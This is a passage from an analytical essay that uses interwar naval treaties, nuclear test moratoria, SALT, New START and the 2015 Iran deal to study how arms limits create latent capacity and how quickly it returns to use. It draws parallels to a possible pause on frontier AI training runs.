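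Katsuya Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, argues that the treaty held back British carriers because Britain already had a fleet of them from the First World War and had to make do with outdated ships, while Japan and the United States started afresh with big hulls. The treaty text only partly supports this. It classed every carrier that existed or was under construction in November 1921 as experimental and let its owner replace it at any time within the total tonnage limit. Britain was therefore allowed to replace its old carriers, and lack of money seems a better explanation for why it did not. Tsukamoto also points to the threat of air attack from the Continent, which competed for the defence budget, and to the Royal Air Force's control over the design of naval aircraft.

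Tsukamoto suggests another case of substitution. The Washington treaty froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam, so the United States could not strengthen its base there and had to rely on carriers to bring aircraft to a battle with Japan. If so, a limit on bases increased demand for ships. But Congress would probably not have paid for the bases the navy wanted even without the treaty. In that case, the navy would have needed carriers just as much, and the treaty would not have caused the increase in demand.

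During these years both navies also improved their methods, which no treaty limited. Japan grouped its carriers with destroyers in a single division in 1928, tested torpedo attacks and dive-bombing in regular exercises, and shared the results with other units. It also developed bombers that could attack ships 650 miles from an island airfield. Tsukamoto attributes this progress mainly to strategy and organisation. The progress resembles algorithmic progress under a limit on compute, because each carrier became more valuable while the permitted number stayed the same. It looks like accumulation, since both navies had reason to improve their tactics with or without a cap on tonnage.

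### Ships designed to be converted

Japan went further by designing ships that complied with the limits but could later be converted to a restricted type, such as the four cruisers of the Mogami class. By 1930 Japan had already built or begun all twelve of its permitted heavy cruisers, so it armed the new ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, which made them light cruisers under the London treaty. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Mogami as CAX*, Japan began building the ships between 1931 and 1934 and completed them in 1935 and 1937. According to Navypedia, a warship encyclopedia, the designers had provided for 8-inch guns from the beginning. The navy fitted these to all four ships in 1939–40.

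The navy wasted very little. NavWeaps records that the navy reused the 6.1-inch mountings on the Yamato-class battleships, on another cruiser and in coastal batteries. The navy also changed the design of the next class, Tone, during construction to give those ships 8-inch guns from the start.

The Mogami class needed modifications because so much had been fitted into a small hull. After ships in the fleet suffered structural damage, designers had to replace many welded joints with rivets, strengthen the hulls and add bulges to the sides for stability. Work on the first two ships continued until 1937 and 1938. By then the standard displacement was about 11,200 tons, above the treaty maximum for any cruiser.

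The submarine tender Taigei, from 1934, fitted the exemption for auxiliaries almost perfectly. The American Division of Naval Intelligence's *Submarine Tenders* (1943) lists her with a top speed of 20 knots and three scouting aircraft, the London treaty's maximum for each. She later became the carrier Ryuho. Japan ordered two more tenders, Tsurugisaki and Takasaki, in its 1934 programme, and according to Navypedia they were designed for fast conversion into carriers. Their listed speed of 29 knots would have disqualified them from the exemption, but the treaty had expired two years before Tsurugisaki entered service in January 1939. The navy also had seaplane carriers that it could convert into tankers, tenders or light carriers.

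Passenger liners provided another reserve. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Japanese navy paid 60 per cent of the cost of two fast liners, and the builders gave them stronger main decks and more height between decks than a merchant ship normally needs. The liners became the carriers Junyo and Hiyo. An earlier group of subsidised liners, the Asama Maru class, never became carriers because all three sank while working as naval transports.

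The London treaty also let Japan keep one surplus battleship, Hiei, for training. The navy had to remove some of her guns and armour, and enough boilers to limit her to 18 knots. After the treaties lapsed, the navy spent three years rebuilding her, and by 1940 she was a fast battleship again. That is a long time in a crisis, but designing and building a new battleship would have taken longer.

### How long conversion took

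These ships give a rough measure of activation time, counted from the decision to convert each ship, or the start of the conversion, until it entered service in its new form.

| Ships | Starting point | Conversion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junyo and Hiyo | unfinished liners designed for conversion | from October 1941, on one account | about 8 months |
| Zuiho (formerly Takasaki) | unfinished tender designed for conversion | January to December 1940 | about 12 months |
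| Mogami class | finished cruisers designed for larger guns | 1939–40 | up to 2 years for all four |
| Four old battleships | finished ships not designed for conversion | studied after June 1942, not carried out | at least 2 years, by estimate |
| Lexington and Saratoga | unfinished battle cruisers not designed for conversion | treaty in February 1922, service in late 1927 | almost 6 years |

The dates for Zuiho come from History of War's *Zuiho (Lucky Pheonix)*. The eight-month figure for the liners is the least certain, because other accounts place the navy's takeover earlier in 1941. Peacetime budgets slowed the American conversions, so the bottom row doesn't show how quickly a country at war could convert ships.

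Even so, preparation seems to have saved considerable time. After losing four carriers at Midway in 1942, Japan considered converting its older battleships. According to another NavWeaps article, surveys showed that converting four of them would take at least two years and use more resources than building carriers from scratch. Counting ships can therefore misstate latent capacity, because one ship may be a year from usefulness while another of the same weight is not worth converting.

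The rearmed cruisers show a further problem with measuring activation time. Japan installed the guns after 1938, at least two years after the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The delay came from yard space, the need to repair the hulls or other priorities, not from the treaties. An inspector who timed only the dockyard work would have underestimated how long Japan took to rearm the ships once it was free to do so.

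Conversion also depended on inputs that the navy had not stockpiled. Engineers replaced the diesel engines of several tenders with steam turbines, which was often the hardest part of the job. Ryuho's new turbines delayed its conversion and then gave constant trouble, and an American air raid damaged the ship in the yard. Two converted seaplane carriers had little to do when they finally entered service, because Japan was desperately short of aircraft and pilots. American forces sank both at Leyte Gulf in October 1944, where Japan was using them as decoys.

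Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JS Izumo, and the History of Convertible Aircraft Carriers* (2018) notes that many of the programme's conversions played large parts in the Pacific War, although most did not survive it. Junyo and Hiyo were among the better ones, even though they were too slow to work well with the main fleet and had no armour.

### Did the treaties increase naval investment?

Naval spending fell in the 1920s, which is the most direct evidence against a large displacement effect. The treaties may still have caused some displacement, because part of the fall would have come with peace anyway and money could have moved into cruisers even as the total shrank. But the savings on battleships plainly did not all go into other ships. The London treaty allowed Japan heavy cruisers weighing less in total than three battle cruisers of Akagi's original design, and before 1922 Japan had been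 planning far more than three new capital ships.

The United States was slow to build even where the treaties allowed it. From 1922 to 1930 no treaty restricted its total cruiser tonnage, yet its first 10,000-ton cruisers, Pensacola and Salt Lake City, did not join the fleet until the winter of 1929–30. After Lexington and Saratoga it completed no carriers until 1934, although half of its carrier allowance was unused. Congress did not want to pay for a fleet of the permitted size and did not authorise one until 1934. In terms of the earlier model, American demand for naval power was fairly elastic during the 1920s, so a cap on battleships did little to raise spending on anything else.

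Japan is the best candidate for displaced investment. A navy free to build heavy cruisers would not have given the Mogami class 6.1-inch guns and then replaced them a few years later, and Taigei's specifications are hard to explain without the treaty's exemption. The treaties clearly changed the form of these ships, but they may not have increased Japan's total spending, because without limits the navy would presumably have spent the same money on ordinary heavy cruisers and carriers.

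The liners are even weaker evidence. *Weapons and Warfare* describes Junyo and Hiyo in one place as a way round the treaty limits, but says in another that planning for them began only after Japan had left the treaty system, and that construction started in 1939. If the later dates are right, the treaty can't have been what made them attractive. *Lawyers, Guns & Money* mentions limited funds alongside the treaty as a reason for convertible ships, and money alone is enough of a reason, because a liner can earn revenue in peacetime and the navy pays only part of its cost. Britain and the United States also turned merchant hulls into escort carriers during the war, when no treaty limited them.

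The growth of navies in the Second World War might look like a huge overhang. Jeffrey Heninger, who had surveyed other technologies for signs of rapid catch-up after a pause, examined navies at a reader's suggestion. He found figures for the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. At first they seemed to show an overhang for the United States between the wars, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers.

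Heninger then discussed the figures with Bean, who writes the blog Naval Gazing, and concluded that he could not trust them. The figures mixed warships with auxiliaries and active ships with those in reserve. They had the wrong years for the retirement of the last battleship and the arrival of the first nuclear submarine, and at some points seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He could not find a dataset for the period that was accurate to within even a factor of two.

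Heninger recognised that better data might not have settled the matter. An industrial country's naval tonnage depends mostly on the international situation, because a government that feels threatened spends a larger share of national income on ships. In the suspect figures, the American navy grows almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but the country was at war for most of that time. Very little of this growth came from a stock built up under the treaties. American yards built most of the wartime carriers from the keel up, so the growth depended on industrial capacity, and the United States would have had a great deal of that without any treaty.

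Of the backfire argument's five premises, the naval case most clearly supports the one that a limit leaves usable inputs free. Navies turned to cruisers, auxiliaries and aircraft almost at once, and when one gap was closed in 1930, Japanese designers moved on to the next. The case also supports the premise that a limit can end while the stock still exists, since Japan left the treaties with convertible ships in service or under construction. The premise that the actors keep wanting the capability and keep their budgets holds much better for Japan than for the United States. Investment in the free inputs rose in some classes, but there is no good evidence that the treaties raised it overall.

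The claim that conversion makes the final outcome worse than having no limit has the least support. Japan did gain a real military advantage, adding several light carriers within a year or so of deciding to convert them. Without the Washington treaty, though, its battleship strength might well have exceeded the 60 per cent of America's that it accepted, because Congress would probably never have paid to finish the American programme begun in 1916. An American admiral could reasonably have preferred facing the converted tenders to facing those extra battleships. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Jordan's history reports that he does not regard the treaty as disastrous for any of the five powers.

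## Nuclear test pauses and readiness to resume

A pause on training runs would stop one decisive experiment but leave the surrounding work unrestricted. Its closest historical parallel is a halt in nuclear testing, rather than the naval treaties, which limited finished ships. From November 1958 to August 1961, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union is known to have exploded a nuclear device, but both could still design weapons, fund their laboratories and produce warheads. A nuclear test showed whether a design worked in practice, similar to how a frontier training run shows whether an AI developer's new methods work.

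### A pause without a treaty

The most detailed American history of this period is William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos, which, like its rival Livermore, designed nuclear weapons, and he interviewed more than 70 people who had taken part. He died before finishing the book, so four colleagues edited it and added an epilogue. They all thought the country needed nuclear tests, which may have influenced how they described the harm a pause did.

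On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, and might then renew the pause from year to year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to the pause, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November. After that both sides stopped. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the US pause to the end of the year, and the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again after giving notice. Khrushchev repeated his pledge the next day.

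American planners at first prepared for the pause to end on schedule. In June 1959 they thought that by 1 November, when the original one-year pause was due to end, they could be ready to test underground in Nevada at 90 days' notice. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, put the chance of resuming tests at about 50 per cent and intended to move a tenth of his testing staff to other work. A Livermore scientist objected that staying at 90 days' readiness would waste a great deal of effort and money. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw both laboratories, withheld approval for the test holes that Los Alamos wanted, and in late September the laboratory took most of its equipment home. This fits the earlier example of idle capacity, in which readiness is worth less once the expected end date moves further away, though tight budgets also played a part.

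The Pacific test site at Eniwetok declined further. The Army had 1,000 people there at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later, although a contractor took over some of their duties. Ogle writes that within about eighteen months a working proving ground had become "an almost useless piece of real estate". Officials let this happen mainly because they assumed nobody would allow tests in the atmosphere again, whatever the outcome of the talks.

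Related programmes kept many of the people together. Livermore promoted Plowshare, a scheme for using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and extract oil. Researchers in the Vela programme studied how to detect other countries' tests. Rover, a project to build a nuclear rocket, gave work to staff in Nevada. By early 1960 the Commission had committed $2.6 million of the year's $4.5 million in test funds to two detection experiments. These programmes had their own purposes but used the same tunnels, instruments and crews as weapons tests. In May 1961 Bradbury suggested deepening a few holes and getting some electronics ready under the "convenient umbrella" of Vela or Plowshare. By the time the pause ended, Nevada had eight or ten sites that could take a full-scale explosion.

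The laboratories meanwhile accumulated designs. In the same letter, Bradbury reported that Los Alamos had five devices on the shelf and could test one about every two weeks if it had the facilities. According to Time's *The Atom*, American laboratories developed some 30 weapons during the pause, and their scientists were anxious to test them. Some planners also looked for places to test that a future ban might not cover, including space 100,000 kilometres or more from Earth. Nobody carried out those tests, but the plans show how quickly the expected terms of a limit can influence research.

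### The Soviet return in 1961

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device two days later. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days. Fourteen had yields above a megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. Ogle's book lists the largest at 63 megatons, though another American estimate was about 50.

The speed of the series clearly required preparation. President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret throughout the negotiations. John Foster, who wrote the foreword to Ogle's book, also saw signs of careful planning. He was hardly neutral, because he had urged Kennedy that summer to resume tests. Both men inferred Soviet intentions from the tests, and neither offered Soviet budgets or orders showing when the work began or how much of it the pause had caused.

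Some evidence suggests that the decision itself came late. At the end of July, Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists were pressing him to test and that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure, but that he had so far held them off. East Germany closed the border in Berlin two weeks later. The Soviet announcement blamed the Western military build-up and French nuclear tests, while Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) links the decision to the deadlock over inspections in the Geneva talks. Khrushchev had reason to present himself as reluctant, so his remarks to McCloy don't establish when he decided.

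The number of tests is consistent with ordinary design work. Spread over the 34 months of the pause, the 45 Soviet tests come to about 16 a year, while the United States averaged about 22 a year between 1945 and 1992. Soviet laboratories could have filled the series with designs that piled up at a normal rate, much as the designs at Los Alamos did, without extra money. Preparing the test ranges need not have taken years, since the United States later organised a large series in the Pacific in about four months.

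The most likely explanation is that design work continued, officials prepared the ranges in case testing resumed, and the Berlin crisis helped decide the timing. That would be accumulation combined with deliberate readiness. Displacement is also possible, but nothing in the American record demonstrates it. The pause probably didn't give the Soviet Union more than continued testing would have, because without a pause it could have run many of the same tests earlier and built on the results.

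### How well the United States responded

On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Two more Soviet tests followed, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing. The United States resumed testing on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

Resuming that quickly meant collecting less data. Officials told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they learned from the test. Bradbury reported that, to his senior staff, the procedure "appears insane". The crews were short of the cable that carries signals from a buried device to the recording instruments, and planners had expected useful data from perhaps four of the early tests. Much of the construction money had gone into tunnels, although the weapons designers would have preferred vertical holes. Ogle's editors attribute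 the quick response to staff whom other programmes had kept employed, and say contingency planning contributed little. They also think the country would have been less ready if the Soviet Union had resumed testing a year or more earlier.

The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. It used British-controlled Christmas Island in the Pacific instead of reopening Eniwetok. According to Time, the operation involved 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships, and Ogle said such a series normally took two years to set up. Several attempts went badly, and a high-altitude test called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth try, in October 1962. Still, Ogle doubted that keeping Eniwetok open would have led to earlier tests or produced more information.

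A stock of untested designs doesn't always create irresistible pressure to test them. Drawing on archives, Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. In July 1961 Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark likewise told the White House that there was no strong military urgency to resume.

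The weapons tested at Christmas Island performed so well that the laboratories seemed able to manage without tests, but underground tests later in the 1960s revealed faults in the designs. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that his laboratory had certified some weapons during the pause without testing them, and that not all of them worked when it later tested them. He also said that the laboratory had lost many people because of the pause. Thorn was arguing against a new test ban, so he had reason to dwell on the failures, but they are still a good reason not to count every untested design as a finished weapon. The same caution may apply to an AI developer's untried algorithms.

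### The 1963 treaty and its safeguards

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. During the Senate hearings the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, insisted on four safeguards, and the Kennedy administration promised them. The United States would maintain strong weapons laboratories, run a vigorous programme of underground tests, improve its ability to monitor other countries, and stay ready to resume testing promptly in the banned environments.

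The treaty moved testing underground without ending it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 928 tests at the Nevada site by 1992, of which only 100 were in the atmosphere. Some of the growth in underground testing would have happened anyway, because American planners already regarded it as the future by 1959 and the Nevada programme restarted two years before the treaty. But the safeguards made a vigorous underground programme a political commitment, so the treaty may well have raised spending on the kind of testing it still allowed. That would be a shift from one kind of test to another, and it doesn't show that the country tested more in total than it would have without the treaty.

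Safeguard C, the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, was a direct attempt to preserve latent capacity. The Air Force supplied aircraft to drop bombs, record explosions and sample radioactive clouds, and a special wing in New Mexico practised test missions with laboratory staff. This worked for several years. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, supporters found other uses for the money. The Air Force withdrew its support in 1975, and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. By 1985, according to Ogle's editors, the military no longer had expertise in running such tests.

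They concluded that a country can resume testing quickly only if its people stay busy with closely related and useful work. In 1978, when President Carter was seeking a complete ban, officials applied this lesson by deciding that any treaty should last only a few years and permit experiments with small nuclear yields, partly so that full testing could restart when it expired. A government that adopts an AI training pause on similar terms would be choosing to preserve latent capacity.

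### Replacing tests after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium on American underground nuclear tests. It barred any test after September 1996 unless a foreign country tested after that date. Several have, so the legal prohibition has lapsed, but successive presidents kept the moratorium as policy. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later, and it has never entered into force.

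In 1993 Clinton ordered a programme, which became known as Stockpile Stewardship, to let the laboratories vouch for existing weapons without exploding them. Scientists use supercomputers to model how a weapon behaves and compare the results with experiments and old test data. Some of these experiments are subcritical, meaning they use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, and officials plan to reach three a year by 2030. Computing is a continuing expense, and Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42* mentions new machines that NVIDIA and HPE are building for Los Alamos.

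For the 2026 financial year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, requested $4.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering, $1.1 billion more than it had requested the year before. It has not funded readiness to resume explosive tests as a separate programme since 2010, but it says that subcritical and other experiments also keep its staff and facilities prepared for a test. The programme has spent billions of dollars on building confidence in the existing warheads, while the official goal for the time needed to resume testing has remained at 24 to 36 months since 1993.

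Stockpile Stewardship is the best evidence of displacement from the history of nuclear testing, because the government set up the programme to do without tests. The amount of displacement is harder to measure, because the laboratories used computer models long before 1992 and would have bought faster computers anyway, and because ending explosive testing saved money.

This investment may have reduced American interest in breaking the limit. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in 2025 that the United States has far more test data and better computing tools than Russia or China, and that if it resumed testing, they could follow and catch up. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports similar views. Testing has become less valuable to the country with the best substitute for it, which weakens the backfire argument's first premise, that the actors still want what the limit prohibits.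 American interest in testing could instead grow if the laboratories use their models to design new warheads that nobody trusts without a test, as some analysts fear.

### Readiness today

The time needed to resume has varied a great deal.

| Kind of test | Time since the previous American one | Time needed to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Underground, 1961 | almost 3 years | 2 weeks after the first Soviet test |
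| Atmospheric, 1962 | about 3½ years | almost 8 months after the first Soviet test |
| Underground, now | 34 years | 24 to 36 months, by the official goal |

The official goal covers only a simple test of an existing weapon with limited measurements, and it assumes the government can overcome legal obstacles. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules would delay a test more than the technical work would. The president could waive many of those rules by declaring a national emergency. A Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* thought a test with minimal measurements would take only months and one with fuller measurements would take longer. Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* mentions a Heritage Foundation proposal to cut the preparation time to six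 months. None of these figures comes from an actual attempt to resume testing since 1992, so they are much weaker evidence than the dates from the 1960s.

Readiness became an issue again in October 2025, when President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told people in Nevada not to expect a "mushroom cloud".

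*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, went further in February 2026, saying that the United States would return to testing at a level set by China or Russia. He also accused China of a small nuclear explosion in June 2020 that a large underground cavity had probably muffled. China denies this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, and the test-ban organisation's monitors can't reliably detect one below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT. American scientists had studied the same method of concealment during the first moratorium. Between December 1959 and March 1960, they set off conventional explosives in salt cavities and found that a cavity muffled the signal roughly as theory predicted.

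Other officials have been more cautious. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Senate that the government had made no specific decision about the form of any testing programme, according to Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*. In May 2026 Wright testified that there was still no technical need for explosive tests, but that the president might have "other reasons" to order one, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. On 30 September NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Like the Vela experiments, the explosion had its own purpose but may also have given the site's crews useful practice.

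### Where the parallel with AI fails

A nuclear test provides information about a weapon that already exists, whereas a training run produces the model itself. A government can stockpile an untested warhead, as the United States did during the first moratorium, but a company can't sell a model it hasn't trained. A training pause therefore denies developers more than a test ban denies weapons designers. Developers would have to complete a new run before they gained anything from their unused chips and ideas.

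But AI developers should find it easier to stay ready. Eniwetok earned nothing during the pause, and the aircraft reserved for atmospheric tests had to compete for money every year, whereas a data centre can have paying customers. AI engineers can also keep practising on permitted runs, so the collapse of Safeguard C is weak evidence that AI capacity would decay in the same way. However, governments funded the weapons laboratories whether or not they tested, while the companies behind the AI training pauses of 2026 depend on investors and customers.

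Resuming after a pause could also produce a bigger jump in AI than in nuclear weapons. Bradbury and Mark expected that resumed testing might double the yield per pound of larger weapons and make smaller ones somewhat more efficient. Those were modest gains for countries that could already destroy each other's cities. Frontier AI is much less mature, so a few years of accumulated chips and methods could add more to what a developer can build.

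Finally, the whole world knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the atmosphere, but a developer could restart a large training run without producing any signal that instruments abroad would detect. Small underground tests are a better comparison here. In the summer of 1961, a panel of Kennedy's scientific advisers could not say whether the Soviet Union had been conducting them in secret, and that uncertainty became one of the arguments for preparing to test again.

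## Warheads and centrifuges kept in storage

The pauses in nuclear testing left weapons laboratories with untested designs. Limits on weapons and centrifuges leave finished equipment, which its owners can destroy, store or put to a permitted use. Analysts have counted much of this equipment, so we can estimate how long its owners would need to return it to service.

### Limiting missiles while warheads multiplied

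The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), was the first agreement to limit American and Soviet strategic forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, both countries promised to build no new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the launch tubes on their submarines. They did not limit bombers or warheads. By then engineers could fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, so either country could add striking power without adding a launcher.

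The United States and the Soviet Union both added strategic warheads in the 1970s. In 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, and it had deployed no more by the time of the SALT talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. Yet its strategic warheads, including those for bombers, rose from 4,000 or 5,000 in 1970 to around 10,000 in 1980, depending on the count. The Soviet total rose from around 2,000 to 6,000 or 7,000. Rose Gottemoeller, who later negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, puts the Cold War peak at around 12,000 in NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

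Most of the American growth in warheads was accumulation, although it looks like displacement from launchers into warheads. The United States was already running a vigorous multiple-warhead programme during the talks and, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, had begun deploying the new warheads by 1972. It had also stopped adding missiles five years before the agreement, so the freeze blocked nothing it was doing.

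There is a stronger case that the freeze led the Soviet Union to shift investment from missiles to warheads. Its land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, and it was deploying about 200 a year when the freeze stopped it. In the mid-1970s it began putting multiple warheads on its missiles, some of which could lift far heavier loads than American ones. But it had good reason to copy the American technology even without the freeze, and the warhead totals can't be used to tell how many warheads the freeze added.

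The negotiators tried to restrict how launchers could be upgraded. The agreement, reprinted by the National Academies, forbids converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)* describes a common understanding that neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Both could still modernise their missiles. In 1974 the two leaders informally agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, but by then the technology was spreading through both forces.

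### The reserves that New START left alone

Later treaties counted warheads too, but only some. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, explains that the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, and did not limit warheads in storage. The negotiators knew that one side might suddenly load its stored warheads, so they also limited missile launchers and bombers to 800 in total, including those not in use, which restricted where those warheads could be loaded.

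*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in February 2026. About 1,770 were deployed, and most of the others were in storage so that crews could load them if necessary. An official American review in 2010 described the reserve as a hedge against technical faults or a worse security environment. The stored warheads are latent capacity, but they come from neither accumulation nor displacement as the opening section defined them. The government already owned the warheads and created latent capacity by taking them out of service without destroying them.

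Knox uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists to work out how far each country could increase its deployed warheads with existing stocks.

| Where the warheads go | United States, now and at most | Russia, now and at most | Time to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 to 780 | 200 to 586 | weeks |
| Submarines | 970 to 1,920 | 640 to 992 | months (about six for the United States) |
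| Land-based missiles | 400 to 800 | 878 to 1,254 | years |
| Total | 1,670 to 3,500 | 1,718 to 2,832 | |

The time needed to load stored warheads depends much more on access to the missiles and bombers than on the warheads. Trucks can carry bomber weapons from a depot to an air base. Submarines return to port in rotation, so the patrol schedule largely determines how long it takes to load the whole fleet. American land-based missiles sit in 400 separate silos, and the country is short of the workers and facilities needed to alter the missiles. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* adds that some of these missiles would need new parts before they could carry more than one warhead.

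The maximum is also more than either military is likely to want. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calculates that full loads would add 800 to 900 warheads to American submarines but describes 400 to 500 as more realistic. Planners want crews to be able to fire a small number of warheads at a single target, which they can't do if every missile is full.

Estimates for Russia are less certain. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and about 810 in storage, so loading all the stored warheads would raise the deployed force by 45 per cent. The same article repeats an earlier estimate of up to 60 per cent, and Knox's figures imply 65 per cent. Knox also cites some analysts who think Russia could add thousands of warheads.

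New START can also be used to test for displacement, because it did not limit short-range nuclear weapons. In about 2021, the US military's nuclear command predicted a significant increase in Russia's short-range arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues find that this has not happened. The US government's estimate has fallen from 2,000–4,000 such weapons some fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000 in recent years. Better intelligence may explain part of the fall, since outsiders can't easily count these weapons, but the figures don't support the idea that a cap on long-range warheads pushed Russia into building short-range ones.

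### Closed tubes and missing tubes

American submarines show how much the method of disarming equipment matters. Each of the 14 Ohio-class submarines has 24 missile tubes, and the navy disabled four on each to comply with New START. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them, starting after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months, if not years, and to meet strong opposition inside the government.

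The navy will have no such option with the next class. Andrea Howard, a naval officer, points out in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026) that 12 new submarines with 16 tubes each will replace the old fleet. This will reduce the total from a design capacity of 336 tubes to 192, and the hull design will fix that number for about half a century. Nobody will have destroyed the other 144 tubes under a treaty, but adding tubes to a submarine designed without them is much harder than reopening closed ones.

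### What both sides have done since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but did not accept it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the treaty a "bad deal".

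Russia has said that it intends to stay within the old limits anyway. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Thomas DiNanno, an American official, reminded other governments that the United States had undeployed weapons it could use "if directed by the president". In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ quoted a source who said the two countries were holding no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

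On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limiting arsenals in the leaders' joint statement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable.

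By then both countries had had enough time to load their bombers, and the United States could have filled its submarines. Kristensen and colleagues' estimates from February and March show no surge, but they come from the first weeks after the treaty ended. Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, and the treaty's expiry ended the obligation to share it, so outsiders could easily miss a partial upload. If neither side has loaded its reserves, the most likely reasons are that both had planned their new weapons around the old limits and that each knows the other could respond in kind. In that case, large latent capacity on both sides may discourage either from using it.

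### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The Iran deal covered an earlier stage of weapons production. Centrifuges enrich uranium for use in power stations or, if it is enriched much further, in bombs. The usual measure of Iran's latent capacity is breakout time, the time the country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Turning that uranium into a usable weapon would take more time.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It had about 19,000 centrifuges installed. For ten years it could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of them, all of its oldest model. It could keep about 1,000 others at a second site but not enrich uranium with them. It had to put the rest, including about 1,000 of a more advanced model, in storage, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's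 nuclear watchdog, monitored them.

Iran also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and sent most of its stock abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* gives the maximum permitted enrichment as 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade. Workers removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have given Iran another way to make a bomb, and filled the core with concrete. Iran could continue small-scale research on better centrifuges as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from that work.

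The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in mid-2019. The table gives rough estimates of breakout time before, during and after the deal.

| Period | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| While both sides kept to it | about 12 months |
| January 2021 | 3 to 4 months |
| Late 2024 | 2 weeks or less |
| Since June 2025 | no reliable estimate |

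American officials gave the figures up to 2021. The estimate for 2024 comes from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, which adds that Iran would probably need several months to more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. The full activation time was therefore much longer than two weeks.

### Old machines and better ones

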